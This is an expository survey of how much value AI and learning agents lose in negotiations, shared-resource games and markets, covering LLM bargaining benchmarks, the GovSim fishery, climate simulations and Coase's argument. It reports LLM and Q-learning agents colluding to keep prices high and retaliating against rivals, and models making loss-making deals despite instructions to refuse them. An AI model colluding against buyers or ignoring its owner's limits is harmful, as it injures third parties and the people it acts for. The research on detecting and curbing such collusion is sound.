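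Delay reduces the value of an agreement. With a discount factor of γ, an agreement in round t keeps a fraction γᵗ⁻¹ of its value. In the game with a yield of 10, suppose the agents negotiate over which of them will be greedy, and γ is 0.9. An immediate agreement gives them 9 in total. An agreement in round 3 is worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, a shortfall of 1.71. A 19% chance of breakdown, with immediate agreement otherwise, would produce the same expected shortfall, since the agents get nothing if negotiations break down.

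The delay and the risk of breakdown are not equivalent for the outsiders. If they too receive nothing until the agents settle, the delay leaves them with 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The risk of breakdown leaves them with only 1.24, because a breakdown harms them rather than just postponing what they get.

The choice of γ can change which of two pairs of agents keeps more value. Suppose one pair always agrees in round 4, while another agrees in round 1 four times out of five and otherwise never agrees. At γ = 0.9, the slow pair keeps 73% of the value and the unreliable pair keeps 80%. At γ = 0.95, the slow pair keeps 86%, while the unreliable pair still keeps 80%.

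### Language models in a supply chain

Liang and Xu measured breakdown, poor terms and delay separately. In their game, a seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. They exchange messages and offers for up to ten rounds, and each offer specifies a quantity and a total payment. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Each agent knows both sides' discount factors, which range from 0.4 to 0.9.

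The study includes 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The table compares three tiers of models with equilibrium play. Efficiency is the share of first-best surplus achieved, where first-best surplus is the combined profit at the ideal quantity.

| Players | Agreement | Average rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after discounting |
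|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Before discounting, the models fell 4.56 percentage points short of the first-best. Failed agreements account for 1.11 points, about a quarter of the gap. Poor terms in otherwise sensible agreements, such as the wrong quantity, account for 2.89. The other 0.56 comes from agreements that gave one side an expected loss, even though the models had instructions to refuse them.

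About 6.5% of agreements were loss-making. They were far more common than failures but caused a much smaller total welfare loss, because an excessive payment moves money from one side to the other without destroying it. The owner who bears the loss is still unlikely to consider it minor. Two older models without reasoning training, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, made nearly all of these agreements.

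Some of the poor terms and delay fit the theory of private information. When buyers expected high demand, Liang and Xu classified an average of 13.8% of their turns as attempts to pass for a low-demand buyer, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers trying to pass for high-demand ones. High-demand buyers agreed to quantities 7.1% below the first-best. Sellers who moved first usually proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, instead of making an offer that would reveal which type of buyer they faced.

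The models lost 33.8% of the first-best surplus once payoffs were discounted for delay. Private information explains little of this loss, since equilibrium players facing the same uncertainty would lose only 3.6%. Discounting also removes the flagship models' advantage, because they reached better terms but took longer.

Liang and Xu describe discounting as a stress test, because a round between software agents takes seconds and the delay may matter very little. At a discount factor of 0.99, three rounds would reduce welfare by only about 2%. The delay matters more if a person has to approve each offer.

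The discounted total also depends on who gets the profit. At discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, a unit of profit agreed in round 3 is worth 0.16 to the buyer and 0.81 to the seller. Giving the seller a larger share therefore raises the measured efficiency of the same contract. Qwen3-Max scored 98.7% before discounting and 50.8% after. The profit split probably explains a small part of this drop, because its buyers took 91% of the profit and buyers in these tests were on average less patient than sellers. Qwen3-Max also took 3.75 rounds on average, the most of any model.

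### Agreements with several terms

In the supply-chain game, only the quantity affects the total, and the models know the profit formulas. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task with AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 negotiations over online shopping, taxi rides, food delivery and flats. A contract specifies a price and other terms, such as delivery speed or the length of a lease. Neither side knows how much the other values these terms. If fast delivery is worth 5 to the buyer and costs the seller 2, including it adds 3 to the total at any price, but the agents have to discover this.

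Five models negotiated with copies of themselves for up to 20 rounds. Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, but the agreed contracts left 33% to 43% of the maximum joint surplus unrealised. A contract counted as efficient if it came within about 5% of the maximum, and an efficient contract counted as fair if it was no more lopsided than roughly 72 to 28. No model met both criteria in more than 8.9% of its agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached efficient contracts most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but many of these strongly favoured one side.

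These results are measured against the first-best, so some of the loss may be unavoidable. Still, the low timeout rate overstates how often the models make acceptable deals. Across all 160 tasks, the models achieved between 29% and 54% of the maximum surplus, counting failed or loss-making outcomes as zero. These figures are lower than those for agreed contracts, and timeouts are too rare to fully explain the gap. Many negotiations therefore probably ended in a contract that left one side worse off than no deal.

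Delay has very little effect here because Liu, Gu and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.99. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 6.6 rounds on average, more than twice as many as the models in the supply-chain study, but the discount reduced its score by only about 5%.

### Finding the right partner

Value can also be lost before bargaining begins, if an agent chooses the wrong party to negotiate with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers looked for suitable restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses. Customers benefited only if an order included everything they needed.

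When the search function returned the three best matches for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the optimum. All the models did worse with an ordinary text search. Welfare also fell when a search returned 100 restaurants instead of 3, by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and they tended to accept the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave quick responders a 10- to 30-fold advantage over businesses with better offers.

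"Welfare" in this study means the customers' gains after paying and excludes the businesses' revenue. A lower price therefore counts as an improvement, although it only moves money between the two sides. If the total included revenue and the businesses had no costs, an order that met a customer's needs would contribute the same amount at any price. The measured shortfall would then come only from unmet needs.

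### Deal rate, surplus and discounted surplus

A high deal rate is weak evidence of a small shortfall. The table compares the share of worthwhile deals the parties reached and the share of the first-best surplus they captured, before discounting.

| Setting | Deals reached | Surplus captured |
|---|---|---|
| Split the difference, uniform values | 56% | 84% |
| Supply chain (Liang and Xu) | 98.9% | 95.4% |
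| AgenticPay (Liu, Gu and colleagues) | 92–99% finished in time | 29–54% |

Traders who split the difference miss almost half of the worthwhile deals but capture more surplus than any model in AgenticPay. The deal rate reflects breakdowns but not how much each deal is worth. It can also include deals that harm one of the parties, and an agent can raise it by accepting any offer.

Surplus measures the size of each missed gain and the quality of the terms, but not who received the gains or how long the parties took. Discounted surplus includes the time, but the result depends heavily on the discount factor, which the researchers chose in both studies. If a study also reports how many rounds each agreement took, an owner can recalculate the loss with a discount factor that reflects the actual harm from waiting.

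## Damage to a shared environment

Parties negotiating over a fishery may keep fishing while they talk and ruin it before they agree. A discount factor doesn't capture this damage, because it represents delay as a steady loss of value.

The fleets can affect the village in three ways: they can take too much from a common stock, leave it unmanaged because talks fail, or do damage through the dispute itself. In the game with a yield of 10, if only one fleet is greedy, it over-uses the stock. When both are greedy, the village's payoff of −2 combines the effect of the failure to agree with the damage from the fight. Separating the two would require knowing the village's payoff if the fleets failed to agree but parted peacefully.

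The payoffs in that game are also the same in every round, regardless of how the agents behaved earlier. Showing how damage to a resource carries over into later rounds requires a different example.

### A lake that refills

A lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. At the end of each month the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. Five users can each take 10 tonnes every month, because the 50 tonnes they leave grow back to 100.

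Suppose one user takes 20 tonnes in the first month. Only 40 remain, and they grow to 80. To bring the lake back to 100, the users have to leave 50, so they can take only 30 in the second month. The table assumes they share this harvest equally.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total | Compared with 10 a month each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy user | 20 | 6 | 26 | +6 |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 6 | 16 | −4 |
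| Whole group | 60 | 30 | 90 | −10 |

For each extra tonne the greedy user takes, the group loses two tonnes a month later. The greedy user bears only a fifth of that loss, so it gains 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 tonnes per extra tonne. With n users the gain is 1 − 2/n, so a sole user would lose by overfishing, one of two users would break even, and the incentive to overfish grows with the size of the group.

Sharing the cut differently changes who bears the loss, but the group still loses 10 tonnes. If the greedy user gets nothing in the second month, it ends up with 20 tonnes, the same as if it had never overfished. The other four get 7.5 tonnes each that month, so each is still 2.5 tonnes short.

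The loss depends far more on how the group responds than on the original 10 tonnes. If every user goes back to taking 10 tonnes in the second month, the lake starts the third month with 60 tonnes and the fourth with 20, when the users empty it. They catch 180 tonnes in total, compared with 600 over a full year of sustainable fishing.

### The cost of failed talks

Now suppose the users are still negotiating quotas, and each takes 12 tonnes a month until they agree. This is only a fifth more than the lake can sustain. Once they agree, they restore the stock as fast as possible.

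| Quotas begin | Stock at that point | Loss over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Month 2 | 80 | 10 |
| Month 3 | 40 | 50 |
| Never | – | 440 |

The parties lose 10 tonnes in the first month of delay and another 40 in the second. By the end of the third month the lake is empty, and an agreement would be worthless. No constant discount factor describes losses that accelerate like this. The disagreement payoff also shrinks as the talks go on, so a party that holds out for better terms worsens its own fallback as well as everyone else's.

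Sanctions can add to the damage. If users punish overfishing by overfishing themselves, the fish stock collapses sooner. Excluding the offender from one harvest removes its gain without taking more fish from the lake.

### Outsiders and later users

When one user takes 20 tonnes, the lake still holds enough for everyone else's catch that month, so the other users are worse off only in the second month. People who depend on the fish left in the water, such as a village that earns its living from birdwatchers, lose at once, because 40 tonnes remain instead of 50. The group's loss of 10 tonnes does not include what these people lose.

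Welfare shortfall also leaves out anyone who will use the lake later. If the game ends after 12 months and only the players' catches count, the social optimum is to take 50 tonnes a month for 11 months and all 100 in the last, for a total of 650. A group that fishes sustainably to the end therefore has a shortfall of 50. But the social optimum leaves an empty lake for the next users, who could have taken 50 tonnes every month. Extending the game only postpones the problem. It is better to include the value of the final stock in the total. If the 50 tonnes left at the end count as the 100 they will become, sustainable fishing scores 700, compared with 650 for emptying the lake.

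Impatience can have the same effect as a final month. A tonne left in the lake becomes two tonnes next month, which are worth 2γ now if the monthly discount factor is γ. If γ is below ½, the players' optimum is to empty the lake immediately. For a forest that grows by 3% a year, felling everything is optimal if the yearly γ is below about 0.97. A discount factor may accurately describe how much a player dislikes waiting, but that is no reason to count a stranger's catch for less because the stranger fishes later.

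### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues used this lake to test language models in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share the lake for up to 12 months. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk freely. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it never recovers. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging greed or cooperation.

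Piatti and colleagues report several measures, because none of them captures the whole result:

- *Survival rate* is the share of runs in which the resource lasts all 12 months.
- *Efficiency* is the total catch divided by 600, so it equals 1 minus the shortfall as a share of the sustainable optimum.
- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and reaches 100% when every agent's total is the same.
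- *Over-use* is the share of individual choices that exceed the sustainable limit.

The table gives averages over the three scenarios, with five runs of each.

| Model | Survival rate | Months survived | Efficiency | Equality | Over-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 55% | 94% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 49% | 91% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 52% | 94% | 16% |
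| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 30% | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 26% | 91% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 17% | 91% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 17% | 57% | 20% |

An efficiency of 17% means that the agents took all 100 units in the first month. Claude 3 Haiku did this in every run and still scored 91% for equality, so a fair division doesn't show that the resource was managed well. Over-use is also a poor guide to damage, because it counts excessive choices but ignores their size. Llama-3-8B scored slightly better on it than Claude 3 Opus, although its groups always exhausted the resource immediately, which a single enormous catch can do.

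Efficiency also falls when agents take too little. GPT-4o's groups lasted 9.3 months on average. At 10 units a month, each agent would have collected 93 units in that time, but the agents averaged 66. The difference probably comes partly from a depleted stock and partly from excessive caution. Piatti and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 Turbo often argued for limits below the sustainable one.

Much of the failure seems to have come from poor reasoning about the resource. When a model chose a harvest on its own, it chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, and models that did better on this test kept the resource going for longer. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. This extended survival by four months on average and raised efficiency by 24 percentage points. The sentence was meant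 to prompt the moral question "what if everybody did that?", but it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they often could not work out themselves.

Conversation also helped. Without it, the four most successful models overused the resource by about 22% more. More than half of what the agents said to each other was negotiation, and in most conversations they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one, though nothing bound them to it.

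Such agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, efficiency from 55% to 31%, and equality from 94% to 72%. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Newer models

Today's models are far better at arithmetic than the ones in the table, so they should find the sustainable limit more easily. They may still exceed it, though. Models in CoopEval defected in dilemmas that they understood well.

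*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents that defeat their own purposes by drawing too much from a shared energy supply. It cites experiments in which capable models failed even though they could have coordinated without giving anything up. Its two benchmarks are a social planner's solution, which checks that sustained use is still feasible, and an open-access calculation, which gives the path of non-cooperative users who put more or less weight on later supply. A group that does worse than the open-access path has made mistakes that self-interest alone cannot explain.

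In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with several recent models and various kinds of contract. Contracts encouraged cooperation, and agents that gave weight to others' welfare did better still. But when the models had to agree on contracts themselves, the results fell well short of those possible under the best contract.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) changes the distribution of power by giving one agent the right to take everything that remains. In the 12-month lake, if the other four agents take 10 tonnes each, this agent could seize 60 tonnes in the first month. It would do better to take 10 tonnes a month for 11 months and seize the 60 in the last, for a total of 170. An agent that is sure of getting the remainder has a reason to preserve it until the end, while ordinary users have less reason to do so because someone else may take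 it first.

### Climate negotiations

The atmosphere is a larger commons. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes RICE-N, a simulation in which each region of the world is a learning agent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each step covers five years and begins with negotiation. The regions then decide how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import and what tariffs to charge.

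Zhang, Williams and colleagues compare two forms of negotiation with no negotiation. In the first, regions bargain in pairs. In the second, regions can join a club that requires a minimum rate of emission cuts, and regions that stay out face tariffs in proportion to how far they fall short of that rate. Both forms significantly reduced warming and spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly, but they also slightly reduced production.

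The version without negotiation shows roughly what happens if talks fail, although it doesn't include a dispute. Failure would look like a slight gain if production were the only measure, and like a pure loss if only temperature were counted, since that leaves out the cost of emissions cuts. A welfare shortfall has to measure climate damage and the cost of preventing it in the same unit.

The club's tariffs are also a sanction that can itself do harm. The survey reports a warning that a uniform border tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless they receive money or technology in return.

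*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) found in a related simulation that cooperative agents consistently reached lower emissions and a stronger economy, while agents with opposed rewards rarely did.

#### Promises with and without penalties

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) model four identical countries that act every year from 2016 to 2085. The countries propose commitments to one another on cutting methane, accept or reject them, and then choose their actual policies. Each country's reward is minus the sum of its climate damage and policy costs, and damage rises with the fourth power of warming.

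The incentive to free-ride is small but persistent. If all four countries make the same effort and one then reduces its own, that country gains 0.09 and the group loses 0.20. With more severe climate damage in the simulation, the country gains 0.29 and the group loses 0.93.

The next table shows results for the middle level of damage. The ranges cover three training runs, and the total reward excludes penalties.

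| Arrangement | Total reward | Peak warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Promises without penalties | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54–1.56 |
| Equal effort (fixed, not learned) | −87.1 | 1.51 |
| Low penalty | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47–1.48 |
| Medium penalty | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47 |
| High penalty | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47–1.48 |

Countries that made promises without penalties did worse than countries with fixed, equal effort. But equal effort is not the social optimum, since countries facing a low penalty did better. Measured against the best result in the table, the shortfall without penalties is at least 3. For the best run without penalties, this is about three times the shortfall measured against equal effort.

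In a simulation by Moll-Elsborg and colleagues, four countries broke some of their commitments when the penalty was low and none when it was medium. A high penalty made them avoid ambitious promises. Peak warming hardly changed, but in the worst run the total reward fell almost to the level without penalties. Someone who looked only at the temperature would miss this loss. The paper presents the simulation as a proof of concept, and real countries differ far more than the four simulated ones.

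The simulation adds 15 years of climate damage to the final reward, so the reward partly reflects the damage the countries leave behind. The reward excludes damage after about 2100.

### Coase's argument

Penalties and taxes need an authority to impose them. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the parties to an externality can often do without one. If their rights are clear and bargaining is cheap, they can negotiate an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start.

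*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the argument with a factory that pollutes a river and a firm downstream. Suppose the factory sells each unit for 10, making q units costs it q²/2, and the pollution from each unit costs the downstream firm 4. Left alone, the factory makes 10 units, which earns it a profit of 50 and costs the downstream firm 40. At 6 units, the profit would be 42 and the pollution would cost 24, so total welfare would rise from 10 to 18. The factory would lose 8 and the downstream firm would gain 16, so any payment between 8 and 16 from the firm to the factory would make both better off.

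If the downstream firm instead has a right to clean water, the factory has to pay it compensation of 4 per unit. The factory's most profitable output is again 6. The rights determine who pays, but output and total welfare are the same in both cases.

With more than two parties, the initial rights can matter more. In the game with a yield of 10, the village might have the right to forbid greedy catches. One fleet would gain 3 by being greedy and the village would lose 4, so they could not agree on a price for permission. Both fleets would stay modest, and all-parties welfare would be 12, the optimum.

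Now suppose the fleets may fish as they like, and one of them is greedy. The village could pay that fleet to be modest, but the other fleet could then turn greedy. To keep both modest by payments alone, the village would have to bring each fleet up to 6, the amount a fleet could get by turning greedy, and that would use up the entire 12. The parties can still share the gain from 11 to 12, but only through a single enforced contract that all three sign.

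#### When the conditions fail

Rights over rivers that cross borders are often unclear. Patel and Ramachandran (2019), in *A Bilateral River Bargaining Problem with Negative Externality*, describe two conflicting principles. Upstream states tend to claim full control of the water that originates in their territory, while downstream states claim the whole flow, unpolluted. Usually no higher authority can tax the polluter, so Patel and Ramachandran favour a negotiated treaty. They assume neither side has private information, which is plausible if jointly run stations measure the flow and the pollution.

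Private information causes the same problem here as in trade between a buyer and a seller. A village that expects compensation has reason to exaggerate its losses, and a fleet that expects payment has reason to exaggerate what it would give up. Scheid and colleagues cite a study of Danish farmers who had the right to pollute and waterworks that could pay them to pollute less. The study found that Coase's prediction failed, and attributed the failure to transaction costs, imperfect information and parties who did not simply maximise their gains.

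Scheid and colleagues relax the assumption that the parties know their payoffs. In their model, an upstream and a downstream player each choose from the same set of actions in every round. The upstream player's reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's depends on both players' actions. Neither player knows the average rewards in advance.

If the players don't pay each other, an upstream player that learns well will settle on the action that is best for itself. If that action is not socially optimal, the externality remains and the total welfare loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if neither player has any regret as defined in the second section.

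Scheid and colleagues then let the downstream player offer the upstream player a payment each round for taking a particular action. They design a method for the downstream player to learn which action to request and how much to offer. If the upstream player follows any no-regret method that meets some mild conditions, the average welfare loss per round shrinks towards zero.

The result depends on the upstream player responding honestly to offers, meaning that it does nearly as well, on average, as if it had made the best available choice in every round, payments included. The theorem therefore covers players that don't know the payoffs, but not players that keep refusing good offers to get better ones later.

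#### Parties who cannot bargain

Coase's argument applies only to people who can make and accept offers. If the village can't take part in the bargaining, it can neither forbid greedy catches nor pay the fleets for modest ones. The two fleets will still agree that one of them should be greedy, however efficiently they bargain with each other.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) discusses cap-and-trade, a remedy based on Coase's idea. An authority caps total harm by issuing a limited number of permits, which the agents trade. Trade moves the permits to the agents who gain the most from them, so the authority doesn't need to know the right price.

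The authority still has to choose the right number of permits. If it issues one permit for a greedy catch, the fleets will trade until one of them uses it, and all-parties welfare will be 11, compared with 12 if it issues none. The authority cannot learn this from trade between the fleets, because a permit is worth 3 to either of them and neither bears the village's loss of 4.

If the villagers could bid, they would pay up to 4 for the permit and leave it unused. But they would need money as well as the right to bid, and a poor village might be unable to raise the 4 even if the fish are worth that much to it. People who will depend on the lake in thirty years cannot bid. Their interests affect the number of permits only if the authority considers them when it sets the cap, or if someone today buys permits on their behalf.

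## Collusion and who is counted

If the two fleets switch from modest catches to taking turns at greedy ones, players-only welfare rises at the village's expense. Firms that agree to keep prices high similarly gain at their customers' expense.

### Two firms and their buyers

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and each chooses how much to make. If they make Q units in total, the price is 12 − Q. The buyers' gain is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay, which is Q²/2.

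If one firm makes y units, the other's most profitable output is (12 − y)/2. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units, because 4 is the best reply to 4. But the firms would earn the most together if each made only 3.

| Outcome | Units made | Price | Firms' profit | Buyers' gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Collusion | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
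| One firm cheats on the agreement | 7.5 | 4.5 | 33.75 | 28.13 | 61.88 |
| Social optimum | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Collusion gains the firms 4 and costs the buyers 14. The buyers pay 2 more for each of the 6 units they still get, which transfers 12 to the firms. The firms give up 8 in revenue on the 2 units they no longer make, and the buyers lose another 2 on those units. The transfer does not change the total, so the whole loss of 10 comes from the 2 units the firms no longer make.

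Competition has a shortfall of 4 and collusion has none when measured by players-only welfare. By all-parties welfare, the shortfall is 8 for competition and 18 for collusion.

The firms face a social dilemma of their own. A firm that cheats on the agreement makes 4.5 units and earns 20.25 instead of 18, while its partner's profit drops to 13.5. The firms' combined profit falls, but the buyers gain enough that total welfare rises by almost 8. Anything that helps the firms trust each other therefore harms the buyers.

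Research on cooperation can miss this harm if it leaves out the buyers. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two Gemini agents play a quantity game with the same payoffs as a market with a price of 15 − Q, where Q is total output. Each agent started at the competitive output of 5 and had cut it to 3.75 by the fifth round. Yao and colleagues call this lower output the social optimum because they add up only the agents' payoffs. The agents' combined profit rose from 50 to 56.25. If the agents are firms selling to the public, the buyers' gain fell from 50 to about 28, and total welfare fell by almost 16.

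The agents' prompts may also have helped them collude. A sample prompt for another game in the same paper includes an explanation that all the players would gain by lowering their bids together, and advice to punish an opponent who exploits this.

### How threats hold a cartel together

Each colluding firm earns 18 per round. A firm that cheats gains 2.25 at once, but if the other firm responds by competing forever, the cheater earns 2 less in every later round. Cheating is unprofitable if 2.25 ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ), so collusion is stable if the discount factor γ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

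With ten firms, the threshold rises to 0.75, because each firm gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit and gains more by cheating. With two firms that take two rounds to notice cheating, the threshold is 0.73. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists similar conditions from research on human cartels. Collusion is easier when a few firms meet repeatedly, can observe each other and can punish credibly. This is one reason competition specialists often recommend sealed bids in auctions, which let a cartel member undercut the others without being detected immediately.

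A short, harsh punishment can deter cheating better than a milder, permanent one. Suppose that after any cheating both firms make 5 units for one round, then return to 3 units each. In the punishment round the price falls to 2 and each firm earns 10 instead of 18. A firm that cheats gains 2.25 immediately but loses 8 in the next round, so a discount factor of about 0.28 is enough to deter it.

The firms must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A firm that made only 3.5 units in the punishment round would earn 12.25 instead of 10, again a gain of 2.25. If the firms then repeat the punishment round, the deviating firm again loses 8, so the same discount factor deters it.

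The economist Dilip Abreu analysed such arrangements in 1988 and called them *simple penal codes*. A simple penal code consists of an agreed path of play and a punishment path for each player. If one player alone departs from the current path, everyone switches to that player's punishment path. The arrangement counts as a penal code only if it is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

The agents in Yao and colleagues' study punished too. When the experimenters forced one agent to raise its output to 5.625, the other raised its own from 3.75 to 5. When the first agent cut its output to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

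Buyers benefit when a cartel carries out its threat to overproduce. In that round, they gain 50 and total welfare is 70, close to the optimum. But a threat that works is never carried out, so buyers would seldom get these low prices. Punishment is worse for outsiders on the lake, where a round in which both fleets are greedy leaves the village with −2.

### Collusion compared with what?

Idowu and colleagues list separating collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem. To calculate whether a group has colluded, one needs a baseline for what the others would otherwise have received.

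*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of collusion for learning agents. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applies it to mean that a group of agents colludes when a change in their strategies raises the payoffs of its members and lowers the payoffs of agents outside it.

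A strict version of such a test requires everyone outside the group to lose, while a weaker version requires only that outsiders lose in total. Suppose nine villagers lose fish when the fleets coordinate, and a tenth profits by selling the fleets fuel. This counts as collusion under the weaker version if the nine lose more than the tenth gains, but not under the strict one.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) sets two conditions for collusion. Third parties must be worse off than at the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and a penal code with real punishments must sustain the outcome. The two-firm cartel meets both, since it leaves the buyers with 18 instead of 32 and relies on a threat.

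In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call a coalition collusive to degree Δ if its choices leave the system designer's intended objective at least Δ below its best possible value. If that objective is total welfare, the cartel has a Δ of 18, but the competing firms already have a Δ of 8. When nobody can guarantee that the agents would reach the optimum, Nakamura and colleagues recommend measuring the shortfall from the result of normal operation instead. If normal operation is competition, the cartel's Δ is 10.

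The definitions give the same result for the cartel but can give different results for turn-taking in the game with a yield of 10. The next table compares the payoffs from turn-taking, 4.5 for each agent and 2 for the outsiders, with three baselines.

| Baseline | Change for the agents | Change for the outsiders | Change in all-parties welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always modest | +1.5 each | −4 | −1 |
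| Mixed equilibrium | +1.5 each | 0 | +3 |
| Same agent always greedy | −1.5 and +1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Turn-taking is collusion by the payoff test if the baseline is mutual modesty, but not if it is either of the other baselines. It meets neither of Sivachandran and Paleja's conditions, because the outsiders average 2 under turn-taking, as they do at every Nash equilibrium of the single round, and the agents need no threats to take turns. Δ is 1 by Nakamura and colleagues' definition if the designer intended to maximise all-parties welfare, and 0 if the designer cared only about the agents.

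A Nash baseline suits markets, where buyers can normally expect competition and the law tries to protect it. It suits a shared resource less well, because self-interested users would harm outsiders even without colluding. If the fleets had been modest for years and then agreed to take turns, the village would lose 4 per round, yet a Nash baseline would show no collusion. The choice of baseline also determines whether the fleets have made the village worse off or merely failed to help it.

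Defining collusion to require a threat also excludes cartels whose members never think of cheating, though these would cost buyers just as much. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports no evidence of credible threats between pairs of pretrained pricing policies, and suggests that realistic collusion may not need them.

Nakamura and colleagues' definition is broad in a different way. If both agents in the yield game are greedy, all-parties welfare is 14 below the optimum, so the pair counts as highly collusive even though the agents have only failed to agree. The definition should be supplemented with separate evidence that the agents were working together.

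### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published a well-known experiment on pricing algorithms. Their agents used *Q-learning*, a method in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action from experience and increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimates. The agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market and could not communicate. They learned to charge more than the competitive price and to retaliate when a rival undercut them.

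Calvano and his colleagues measured collusion by how far profit had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. In the two-firm example, this *collusion index* is 0 when the firms earn 32 and 1 when they earn 36. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the players-only shortfall to its value under competition.

Some evidence comes from real markets. Sivachandran and Paleja cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose in places with two stations when both adopted algorithmic pricing. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that its software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases.

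#### Penalising retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja designed a training method, CURB, to stop agents from learning such threats. An agent that threatens its rival has to behave differently after the rival cheats than after the rival cooperates. CURB measures this difference by the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action. Suppose a firm always produces 3 units after cooperation, but after cheating it produces 5 units with probability 0.8 and 3 units otherwise. The distance is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. It would be 0 if the firm ignored its rival's behavior, and 1 if the firm never produced the same amount after cheating as after cooperation.

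During training, CURB subtracts λ times this distance from the agent's reward in every round, so an agent disposed to retaliate loses reward even when nobody cheats. Sivachandran and Paleja prove for two players that if λ is large enough and learning settles on a penal code, the code contains no punishments.

This alone does not guarantee competitive prices, because the agents could each settle on the monopoly price regardless of what the other does. To teach each agent that undercutting is profitable, CURB also adds artificial experiences to its training in which it undercuts its rival without retaliation.

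Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB in the market from the 2020 experiment, with two sellers and 15 possible prices. The table includes two rules that a sales platform could use to steer customers towards cheaper sellers. The researchers trained agents under each rule, then tested them without it.

| Training | Average prices of the two sellers | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.88 |
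| Platform favours low current prices | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Platform also considers past prices | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.003 |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.002 |

A λ of 0.05 had almost no effect. The penalty for retaliation alone reduced collusion only partly, and the artificial experiences alone did almost nothing. With three sellers, the index came close to zero only at the higher λ. CURB also removed collusion in a quantity game like the one above and reduced it substantially among agents that used neural networks.

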